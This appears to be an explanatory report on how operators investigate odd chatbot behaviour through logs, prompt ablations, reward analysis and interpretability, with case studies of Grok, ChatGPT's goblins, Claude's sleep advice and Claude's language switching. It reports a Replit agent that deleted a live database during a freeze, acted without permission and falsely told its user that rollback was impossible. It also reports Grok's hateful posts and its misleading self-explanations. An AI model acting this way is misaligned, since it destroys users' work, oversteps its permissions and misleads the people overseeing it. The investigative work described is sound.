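Models can learn to identify some causes of their answers, if those causes are in the text they read. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict how an answer would change without a cue. They also altered the model's activations at many points, and found that changes which shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. The explanation apparently relied on much of the same computation as the answer. But this depended on also training the model to keep behaving much as it had before.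 Without that extra training, its explanations fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

Guo and colleagues could find the right explanation for each training example just by deleting the cue and asking the question again. A similar method for explaining where habits come from would need many models with the same habit but different training histories, each labelled with its true history. A company could build a few hundred of these, as Shenoy and colleagues did for habits. Even then, the adapter could succeed only if the different histories had left some difference in the weights.

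## What can prompts and reply logs show about the cause?

Every request to a commercial chatbot passes through its operator's servers, so the operator can store what the model read, what it wrote and which software was running. These records exist before anyone asks about a strange reply, so later news coverage can't influence them as it can the chatbot's own explanation. Five kinds of record matter most in a log audit.

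| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The exact context sent to the model | Whether the model could read a suspect instruction, memory or web page when it replied |
| Prompt versions, with times and authors | When each line appeared and whose account added it |
| Model and software versions | Whether the weights or the surrounding software changed at the same time |
| Sampling settings | How much the replies should vary by chance, and how to repeat a request fairly |
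| Replies by date and product | When the topic became common, and where it never appeared |

The exact context is the most valuable of these records, and the system prompt alone is a poor substitute. In July 2025, when users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) recorded xAI's explanation and the prompt change that followed. Someone who checked only the old prompt would have missed the search result that supplied the name.

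### From a complaint to a suspect

An investigation starts by measuring how often the topic appears, hour by hour or day by day, in replies to requests that have nothing to do with it:

rate = (unrelated requests whose replies raise the topic) / (all unrelated requests)

Leaving out related requests matters because users change what they ask once a chatbot starts misbehaving. xAI cited "increased abusive usage" when it switched Grok off on X in July 2025. A count of all offensive replies that day would have included many that users had deliberately provoked. The replies also have to be a random sample from the log, since people mostly post screenshots of the strange ones.

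The investigator then looks for a change that took effect just before the rate rose. That change may have only worsened an older fault. One bug described in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem began sending some requests to the wrong servers on 5 August, and initially affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, more than three weeks later, engineers adjusted how they spread traffic across servers. This increased the share of affected requests, which peaked at 16% two days later.

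Comparing products can narrow the search for a cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes complaints in spring 2026 about Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so investigators could focus on the software around the models. They eventually found three changes, from 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. Each affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a general decline that matched no single date.

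### Replaying the logged requests

Once investigators suspect a cause, they can replay logged requests by sending the same contexts to the same version of the model with the same settings. They should reuse any search results from the log, because if the model searches the web again, it may find articles about its own misbehaviour, and those alone could make it raise the topic.

Even a perfect replay may not reproduce the original reply, because the software draws tokens at random. Replies can differ even at a "temperature" of zero, a setting that always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1, so the order of additions affects the result. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change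 that order. In the company's test, which Suiche summarizes in a blog post, 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different replies, all of which matched for the first 102 tokens.

A single replay is therefore weak evidence for or against a suspected cause, and the investigator has to compare rates over many replays. A fault can also disappear while someone is investigating it. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on. In 2026, two unrelated experiments hid one of the Claude Code faults from the staff looking for it, who needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

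### Removing one line at a time

Suppose a chatbot keeps bringing up lighthouses, and the prompt history shows that someone added a line about them the day before. An investigator replays 2,000 requests unrelated to lighthouses under three versions of the prompt. The numbers are invented.

| Version of the prompt | Replies that mention lighthouses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 900 | 45.0% |
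| Suspect line removed | 4 | 0.2% |
| Another line removed, suspect line kept | 890 | 44.5% |

effect of the suspect line = 45.0% − 0.2% = 44.8 percentage points

With this many replays, chance could shift the result by about two points either way, which is too little to explain the effect. The last row, where a different line was deleted, checks whether deleting any line would make the lighthouses disappear. Its rate is half a point below that of the full prompt, well within the roughly three points that chance could produce. Confirming a real effect of half a point would take about 80,000 replays of each version.

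The investigator then puts the suspect line back and runs the requests again. If lighthouses again appear about 900 times, the test conditions probably stayed the same. If they appear only 300 times, something else changed between runs, perhaps because the model was updated, and the first comparison is doubtful.

The line caused about 896 of the 900 lighthouses, assuming it never prevents one. To conclude the same about the replies that users received, the investigator also needs logs showing that the line was in the context for those replies. The four lighthouses that appeared without the line must have another explanation, such as a stored memory or chance.

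The result doesn't show that the line would be enough by itself. It might work only in combination with another instruction, and the third version of the prompt rules out just one candidate. Replaying the requests with only the suspect line in the prompt would test this. We also can't tell from the numbers what the person who wrote the line wanted, since an instruction never to mention lighthouses could conceivably produce the same table.

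Real effects can be far smaller. One of the changes to Claude Code was a line in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, it ran more ablations with a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and then withdrew the line. The first tests had missed the problem because an ablation reveals only effects that someone measures. Ablations can therefore also miss an unrequested topic that nobody has complained about yet.

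### xAI's account of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. People first suspected the system prompt, which xAI publishes. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI had recently instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Another line in the prompt encouraged "politically incorrect" claims, and NPR reported that xAI removed it on the day of the posts.

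Late on Friday, xAI blamed different text, a set of retired instructions that a code update had accidentally added to Grok's context. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of the explanation, and those passages match a copy of the full statement by xAI (2025) posted on another website. According to the statement, xAI made the update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. It changed code "upstream" of the Grok bot, meaning software that runs before the model receives its input. The instructions stayed in Grok's context for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM the next day. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model and did not affect its other Grok services.

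xAI also said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the wording responsible. It named three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in the thread, including hate speech. The company deleted the whole set of instructions, then simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off to check that the problem was gone.

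This account is much better than the one xAI gave in May, because it includes the wording, a mechanism and a description of the test. But xAI didn't publish how many requests it replayed, how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line, or whether it removed the lines separately or together. The eleven retired instructions included one that called Grok "maximally based" and another that required it to mention any news or world event related to a post. xAI may have had good evidence for ruling out these two as causes, but it didn't release any.

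The timing supports xAI's explanation. Richard Lawler of The Verge noted that the lines xAI blamed were separate from those it had added to the public prompt a day earlier. If the public lines had been enough to cause the outburst, it probably would have begun sooner. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that on 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers, but mentions no second outburst. This is slight evidence against the public line being the sole cause, though xAI had changed other things by then.

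The two sets of lines could also have worked together. A proper test would measure the rate of hateful replies with both sets, with each set alone and with neither:

joint effect = (rate with both) − (rate with old lines only) − (rate with public lines only) + (rate with neither)

If the rate were 20% with both the old and the public lines, 1% with either set alone and 0% with neither (invented numbers), the joint effect would be 18 percentage points. An investigator who left the public lines in place throughout would attribute almost all of the 20% to the old lines. xAI's statement doesn't specify whether the public lines were present during its ablations.

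The *New York Times* ran a partial test, The Decoder reports, by putting 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using system prompts from different dates. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. So changing the system prompt can shift Grok's political answers considerably. But survey questions can't recreate what happened on 8 July, when Grok's input also included users' posts and, if xAI is right, instructions that its engineers had retired.

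Some critics doubted that users' posts explained much. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to a TechCrunch article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Engadget reported that some of Grok's Nazi references came without any prompting. xAI's explanation partly allows for this, because an instruction to be engaging could lead to hateful replies even in a harmless thread. The company could settle the question by replaying only threads without extremist posts. If Grok produced nearly as many hateful replies there, copying the tone of the thread would be a minor cause at most.

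Grok's replies also offered explanations, as they had in May. They told users that the name "MechaHitler" was "pure satire", and PolitiFact quotes Grok giving "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" as the cause. That conflicts with xAI's claim that the language model wasn't at fault. After xAI posted its statement, Grok's replies also began to cite "deprecated code" as a cause.

### Trying the restore

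Anyone with access to the system can test some of a model's claims without a log. In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told him a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that Replit had also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups and a one-click restore, according to The Stack (2025).

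The agent's claim was about what was possible at that moment, so one successful restore was enough to refute it. A failed attempt would have been much weaker evidence, because Lemkin might have used the wrong procedure or a damaged copy. Restoring can also overwrite newer work, so it is safer to copy the current state first.

The agent's account of why it had deleted the data is harder to test. It said that it had run commands without permission and had panicked in response to empty queries. Engineers could use logs of its commands and the database's responses to confirm that it ran the commands and that the queries came back empty. To find out whether empty results make the agent more likely to delete data, they could replay the task many times on a disposable copy, with and without empty results. But even a large difference would show only that empty results led to deletions, and no record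 that Replit keeps could establish that the agent had panicked.

### When replies are missing

Public logs can understate how often a chatbot raised a topic if some of its replies have been deleted. Many of Grok's July posts disappeared, NPR reported, as most of its South Africa replies had in May. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 public replies raised a topic and the company removed 80 of those 100. Someone who counted the remaining replies would find the topic in 20 of 920, or about 2%, when the true rate was 10%. The company may still have private copies of the deleted replies.

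Privacy rules can distort the sample in the opposite direction, because Anthropic's engineers have less access to conversations that users haven't reported as feedback. A sample of reported conversations contains mostly failures, so it can help engineers reproduce a fault but gives a poor estimate of how common the fault is. If the company didn't store the search results or extra instructions in the context, it can't replay the request exactly, even if it kept the replies.

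### A trigger in the prompt, an origin in training

xAI's ablations, as it described them, varied the instructions and kept the model the same. They could identify which lines triggered the hateful replies, but not why this model responded to a request for engaging, human-sounding posts by praising Hitler. Most people who read the same three lines would not do that.

Musk blamed the model. On 12 July he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing answers and "mechahitler" (Maginative, 2025). He said he had spent several hours trying to fix this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the large model that xAI trains before turning it into a chatbot. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* quotes an earlier company statement that also mentioned places where Grok's training could be improved. These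 remarks seem to contradict xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the language model, but both could be true if the old instructions brought out a tendency the model already had.

Engineers could test this with a different kind of replay, giving the same instructions and threads to an older version of Grok or to another company's model. If only the July model produced hateful replies, the instructions alone couldn't explain them, and something about that model's training must have contributed. In that case, a prompt without those lines might also bring out the same tendency. To find out which part of the training contributed, engineers would have to examine the training data and rewards, which a log of prompts and replies doesn't contain.

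## How did OpenAI trace ChatGPT's goblins to a training reward?

To explain ChatGPT's goblins, OpenAI had to examine the scores it had used in training as well as prompts and replies. For months the model had been bringing up goblins and gremlins in unrelated conversations. According to Exame's *O Claude manda você dormir* (2026), a product manager told the *Wall Street Journal* that ChatGPT had called a flaw in some code a classic little goblin, and had mentioned goblins more than 20 times in one conversation. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn made of text characters, it drew something that looks more like a goblin; The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the drawing.

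Many people first heard about the problem through OpenAI's attempt to suppress it. OpenAI publishes the system prompt of Codex, its programming assistant, and in late April 2026 readers found that the version for GPT-5.5 instructed the model never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant (Willison, 2026). OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

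### Counting a word

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's goblin habit in November 2025. Users had complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more common.

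A before-and-after comparison like this is weak evidence about the cause, because a new release changes many things at once. OpenAI also hasn't published the rates behind the percentages. If one reply in 100,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch (an invented figure), most users still wouldn't have seen one after a 175% rise, which may be why the company wasn't alarmed.

OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may also be older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a blogger who searched old ChatGPT conversations, found goblins and gremlins going back to GPT-4o. One person's chats can't establish a trend, but the model must have mentioned goblins occasionally before the reward had any effect, because reinforcement learning can only favour words that a model already produces. Ace Linguist had assumed that OpenAI was deliberately imitating the humour of Tumblr, a social network whose users often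 call themselves goblins. OpenAI's report doesn't explain where the earliest mentions came from.

### One personality with most of the goblins

GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins so much more often that OpenAI investigated again. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added its own text to the system prompt. The text for "Nerdy" described a playful mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

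(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as a response from the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that if the model had picked up a fashion from the internet, the goblins would have been spread more evenly. But if the fashion was a playful one, a prompt that asks for playfulness would also make it appear more often. We also can't tell from this correlation alone whether the extra goblins came from the prompt or from the people who chose it, who may like fantasy games.

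OpenAI also compared goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 with those in GPT-5.2 for each personality.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | New rate as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | about 40 |
| Quirky | +737% | about 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | about 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | about 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

Apart from Nerdy, the personalities that sound most playful had the largest increases. Training could have taught the model a playful habit that some prompts brought out and others suppressed. But OpenAI could also have separately rewarded playfulness in Quirky, so the table alone isn't enough to identify a single source.

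### What the reward favoured

OpenAI suspected that the goblins came from the part of training that teaches the model to follow a personality. With help from Codex, investigators compared replies from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately because it tended to give higher scores to the replies with those words.

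OpenAI doesn't give a formula, but the comparison for each dataset (a collection of training tasks) presumably looked something like this:

uplift = average score with a creature word − average score without one, on the same tasks

The uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes this figure correctly, but Exame confuses datasets with replies when it reports that the reward favoured creature metaphors 76.2% of the time. The figure also doesn't measure how much higher creature replies scored. An uplift of a hundredth of a point in 16 of 21 datasets and zero in the other five would also give 76.2%. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the uplift.

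OpenAI hasn't published the number of datasets either, but 21 is the smallest number that can produce this percentage. If creature words made no difference and each dataset was equally likely to favor or disfavor them, at least 16 of 21 would favor them only about 1.3% of the time. But OpenAI uses many reward signals, and among 50 signals, there would be about an even chance that at least one would produce a result this strong by luck. Coincidence is unlikely mainly because the signal that stood out was the one for the personality where the goblins were already concentrated.

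Comparing replies to the same task rules out different questions as the reason goblin replies scored well, but it doesn't rule out other differences between the replies. A reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could test this by changing "goblin" to "glitch" in a reply that calls a software fault a goblin, then scoring it again. If the score stayed the same, the higher scores came from something else that tended to accompany goblins. The report doesn't mention such a test.

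Either way, the word would become more common, but the difference affects how to fix the problem. If the reward favors whimsical metaphors in general, a model that stopped mentioning goblins could start mentioning another creature instead. OpenAI did find other creatures among the model's verbal tics, including raccoons and pigeons, although most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Even a small uplift can have a large effect over a long training run. If, hypothetically, each round of training made a creature word 5% more frequent, the word would be nearly 39 times as frequent after 75 rounds. That is close to the increase in Nerdy responses between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

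Codex runs on OpenAI's own models, and GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in Codex too. But the investigators used Codex to search and compare records, not to explain its own mentions of goblins. Anyone with the same records could repeat the comparison with a different program and catch Codex's mistakes. If the investigators had asked ChatGPT why it mentioned goblins, they couldn't have checked its answer this way.

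### How the habit reached other personalities

The reward applied only when the model was playing Nerdy, so it didn't directly explain goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI therefore measured how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins at different points in training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented numbers, a tenfold rise in both would take mentions from 1% to 10% of replies with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it.

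This can happen partly because the model uses the same weights for all its personalities. An adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely after a Nerdy prompt may also make it somewhat more likely after other prompts, unless training teaches the model to limit the change to Nerdy prompts.

OpenAI describes a second, slower way the goblins spread. Companies often reuse replies that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once the reward had made goblins more common in those replies, the model could learn to mention goblins by imitating them, even without the reward. It would then mention goblins more often in the next batch of examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

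The evidence for this feedback loop is weaker than the evidence about the reward. Finding goblins in the data shows that the model could have learned to mention them from it, but OpenAI doesn't report how many there were or whether removing them changed a model's replies. A different reward could also explain the parallel rise. If it had encouraged whimsical metaphors under every personality, mentions would have risen at the same time with and without the Nerdy prompt, even if the habit hadn't spread from one to the other.

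OpenAI's figures for released models are also hard to reconcile with the parallel rise during training. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, goblin mentions became about 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under Default. Both measurements may be right, because one tracked a model through training and the other compared different models in use, where the default prompt may have suppressed the habit. OpenAI doesn't discuss the discrepancy. The small increase under Default suggests that whatever spread during training had a much weaker effect on most users.

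### Retiring Nerdy

In mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Removing this suspected cause was the closest the investigation came to an experiment on ChatGPT itself. If former Nerdy users had then seen goblins as rarely as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds.

The drop also helps separate the effect of the Nerdy prompt from the effect of the people who chose it. Most of those people presumably kept asking ChatGPT about the same things after OpenAI withdrew the personality. If their questions had been producing the goblins, the goblins should have stayed. So the prompt was probably a major trigger, although OpenAI didn't compare these users with a similar group that kept Nerdy.

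But withdrawing a personality doesn't change a model's weights, so doing so can't show how the model acquired the habit. GPT-5.5 is better evidence. It never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit was probably in its weights. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, also saw the increase in its own traffic and noted that it had given the models no instruction about goblins.

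OpenAI had by then removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training when the company found the cause. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins at once, so OpenAI added the instruction against them. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* shows that the instruction appears among guidance on tone, near a reminder that the final answer should match the model's personality. The instruction can keep goblins out of replies, but it doesn't remove the tendency from the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can run a small prompt ablation to measure the instruction's effect, though not the reward's.

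The habit can be hard to provoke on purpose. Just before OpenAI published its report, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* described an outside test of five GPT models. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 chose "giraffe" ten times out of ten. The five models mentioned goblins in only two of 50 replies to an open question about fantasy and adventure, which each model was asked ten times without a system prompt. The author took this as evidence against explanations based on human feedback in training. After OpenAI's report, the author added a note that the blogger Scott Alexander, who had proposed such an explanation, seemed to be right.

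The test probably failed because OpenAI had found the goblins in metaphors, and one-word answers and questions about fantasy leave little need for those. Ten replies are also too few, since a model that mentioned goblins in a quarter of its replies would still go ten replies without one about 6% of the time. The conversation can matter too. A commenter on the same page had asked for a wry sense of humour, told GPT-5.5 that they liked its goblins, and then got goblins and tiny hats every other turn.

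### What retraining would add

None of OpenAI's comparisons changed the reward while keeping the rest of training the same. To do this, OpenAI could take a version of the model saved before the personality training and train two copies on the same tasks, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. It would then compare how often each copy mentions goblins in reply to ordinary requests, without the Nerdy prompt. If both picked up the habit equally, the reward couldn't have spread it. Because training involves chance, OpenAI would need several copies of each kind. Testing the feedback loop as well would take four kinds of copy, with and without the reward and with and without the goblin examples in fine-tuning. This would be very expensive for a model the size of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has little reason to pay for it if it mainly wants to get rid of the goblins.

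OpenAI's fix won't fully settle the question either. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so if later models mention fewer goblins, it will be hard to separate the effects of these two changes from each other and from those of other differences between the models.

Researchers can run cleaner experiments when they control the training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes training a model on pairs of better and worse replies while adding a reward for a chosen trait. Increasing the reward's weight made the trait more common but slightly reduced accuracy. Ideally, we would see the same relationship between the Nerdy reward and goblins. But the method barely worked on sycophancy in general. Increasing the weight only returned sycophancy to roughly its level before this stage of training, and large weights made the model less accurate. The researchers suspect that their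 data contained too little information about sycophancy. So training may not change a trait much even when a reward favours it, and OpenAI's audit can't show how much of the rise in goblins came from the Nerdy reward.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a smaller example of a reward with odd side effects. It compares versions of Qwen3-4B, a small public model, trained to write stories under different reward schemes. On a measure of repeated phrases, the original model scored 11.51. One scheme raised this to 13.58 and another lowered it to 7.52. Models trained under the first scheme also inserted stray tokens into their stories, including a string of symbols in the middle of a sentence about a reporter. The schemes differ in more than one way, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused these effects, but it does show that changing how a model is scored can change its writing in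 unintended ways.

### Claude's advice to go to sleep

Claude keeps telling people to go to bed. This is a harder case for Anthropic than the goblins were for OpenAI, which could search for a word. In *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found hundreds of complaints on Reddit going back months. Claude told one user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight", and another user said it often recommended rest at 8:30 in the morning.

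Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called Claude's habit of telling people to go to sleep a "bit of a character tic" on X on 11 May 2026 and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026) adds that Claude sometimes told him to sleep during the day, and that he found the advice useful when the timing was right but sometimes too "coddling". His posts show that Anthropic knew about the habit and didn't want it in this form. But "character tic" only names the habit and, like "weighted too heavily", doesn't identify a cause.

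Outside experts offered several explanations for why Claude brought up sleep. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Fortune that Claude was reflecting thousands of books about people's need for sleep. Other chatbots have presumably learned from many of the same books, so this doesn't explain why Claude became known for it. Leo Derikiants, who co-founded an independent AI laboratory, suggested that the cause might be a hidden system prompt, or that Claude might start saying goodnight when a conversation had nearly filled its context. He said that only further research by Anthropic could settle the matter.

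Some users suspected that Anthropic wanted to save computing power, but there is no direct evidence for this. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers it unlikely because Claude has no information about a user's usage and Anthropic had recently arranged for much more computing capacity. Neither argument is very strong, since Claude can usually see that a conversation is long, and a company that is buying capacity may be short of it.

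Another theory is that Claude tells people to rest because of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. IBM quotes passages in which Anthropic asks Claude to pay attention to users' wellbeing and avoid encouraging excessive engagement. If a training reward meant to encourage this gave higher scores to replies that told people to rest, the habit could have spread much as the goblins apparently did. That would explain why the advice sounds caring and why it comes at the wrong time of day. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this theory without the training scores.

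Anthropic could test most of these ideas with its own records. If a nearly full context is responsible, the advice should become more common as conversations get longer and rarer when engineers replay the same request with a shortened history. If the advice is a side effect of wellbeing training, versions of Claude saved before that training should give it less often. Measuring the advice would take more care than counting mentions of goblins, because Claude may word it as "get some rest", "call it a day" or something else, and some users do ask about sleep.

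Gadget Review's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep* claims that Anthropic admitted the cause was overzealous safety training, but McAllister's quoted remarks contain no such admission. At the end of June, *Claude fordert Nutzer auf, schlafen zu gehen* (2026) still reported that experts had different explanations. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a cause since then, although its long technical reports on new models could contain one that the press has missed.

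## What can interpretability add to prompts and logs?

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Investigating this unrequested change of language posed a similar problem to investigating an unrequested topic. The transcripts showed the behaviour, but the prompts contained no request for it, so Anthropic's researchers had little evidence of its cause. They therefore used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between its input and its output.

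The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes a distressed user who wrote to Claude in English at 3 a.m., mentioning a mother asleep in the next room and a glass of vodka. Claude replied in Russian. The obvious guess is that the mention of vodka prompted the switch.

### Turning activations into text

The researchers' tool was a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. It consists of two models, both modified copies of the model under investigation. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for a single token and writes a short description of them. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the original activations. Training adjusts both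 models to reduce the rebuilding error:

error = average of ‖original activations − rebuilt activations‖²

The double bars with the square mean that the software subtracts one list of numbers from the other, squares each difference and adds up the results. To put the error on a meaningful scale, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activations:

share of variance explained = 1 − error / (error from always guessing the average)

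If guessing the average activation gave an error of 1 and the reconstructor gave an error of 0.3, the share of variance explained would be 0.7. The versions for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions carried much of the information in the activations but lost at least a fifth of the variance.

A description can score well without being readable. In some early experiments, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. Training on the summaries alone gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4. Some of the descriptions' vocabulary therefore comes from Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what models think,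 and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The verbalizer has two advantages over a chatbot asked to explain itself. It isn't given the conversation, so it can't repeat a news article the chatbot found. It also gets the same neutral instruction every time, so nobody can lead it with a question such as "Did someone program you to do this?" But it is still a language model producing plausible text, and it can make things up.

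### From the activations to the training data

The idea that the user's first language was really Russian recurred in the descriptions of Claude's activations on the 3 a.m. message, even for words before "vodka". Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word "vodka" wasn't necessary for a Russian answer.

The researchers then examined five transcripts in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. In every transcript, the language Claude switched to appeared in the descriptions well before Claude wrote any of it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the verbalizer were just inventing foreign speakers, it should have named the wrong languages too.

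None of this explained why Claude so readily guessed a user's native language. The researchers suspected that some of the supervised fine-tuning examples were faulty, perhaps because someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would have to predict a Russian answer to an English question, with only faint traces of Russian in the translated prompt as clues. When the researchers searched the training data, they found examples that matched this description.

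Other research supports the idea that a model's activations can contain information about a writer's native language. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used 849 English essays by writers with nine first languages. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small public model, to identify the writer's first language from the essay or from descriptions of its own activations while reading the essay. It did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question. So its activations contained more information about the writer than its answers from the essay showed. The much larger Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the language far more accurately from the essay alone, so the gap between what a model's activations contain and what its answers show may be smaller in stronger models.

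In the language-switching case, the activations suggested that Claude had formed a view about the user's native language, but they did not show where it had learned to do so. The training data contained examples that could have taught it. Neither finding shows that removing those examples from training would have stopped the switching. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) nevertheless describes them as the data "that caused this". This is probably right, because the researchers predicted an unusual kind of error before they found it, and the error would reward exactly the behaviour they saw. But the case study does not report how many of these examples there were or compare Claude with a model trained without them.

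The researchers might also have found the faulty data without reading any activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked at four cases, including this one, in which natural language autoencoders had suggested a cause. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone. An engineer could also have searched for English prompts with foreign answers as soon as the first complaint arrived. However, a guess made before an investigation is only one plausible guess among others. The early and persistent mentions of Russian gave the researchers a reason to pursue this guess first.

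### When the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions contain many false details. The researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, and one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Anyone can catch this error by checking the prompt, but it is much harder to catch a description that wrongly attributes to the model a belief about the user, because there is no transcript of the model's beliefs.

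Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than names and quotations, because the themes are more often correct. They also give more weight to a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens. Finally, they test a claim by deleting it from the description and measuring how much the reconstructor's error increases. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

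The researchers also try to confirm a description with a different method. In one test, Claude had to do a sum with the answer 491 using a calculator tool that they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate technique, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported the same explanation, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

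The reconstructor can automatically catch a description that comes from a different conversation, but it may miss a single false claim, even though a false description should produce the wrong activations. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether the reconstructor of one publicly released autoencoder could tell which of two descriptions better fitted a given set of activations. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the wrong description came from a different conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the wrong description was a fluent copy of the right one with one claim made false. The second result came from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

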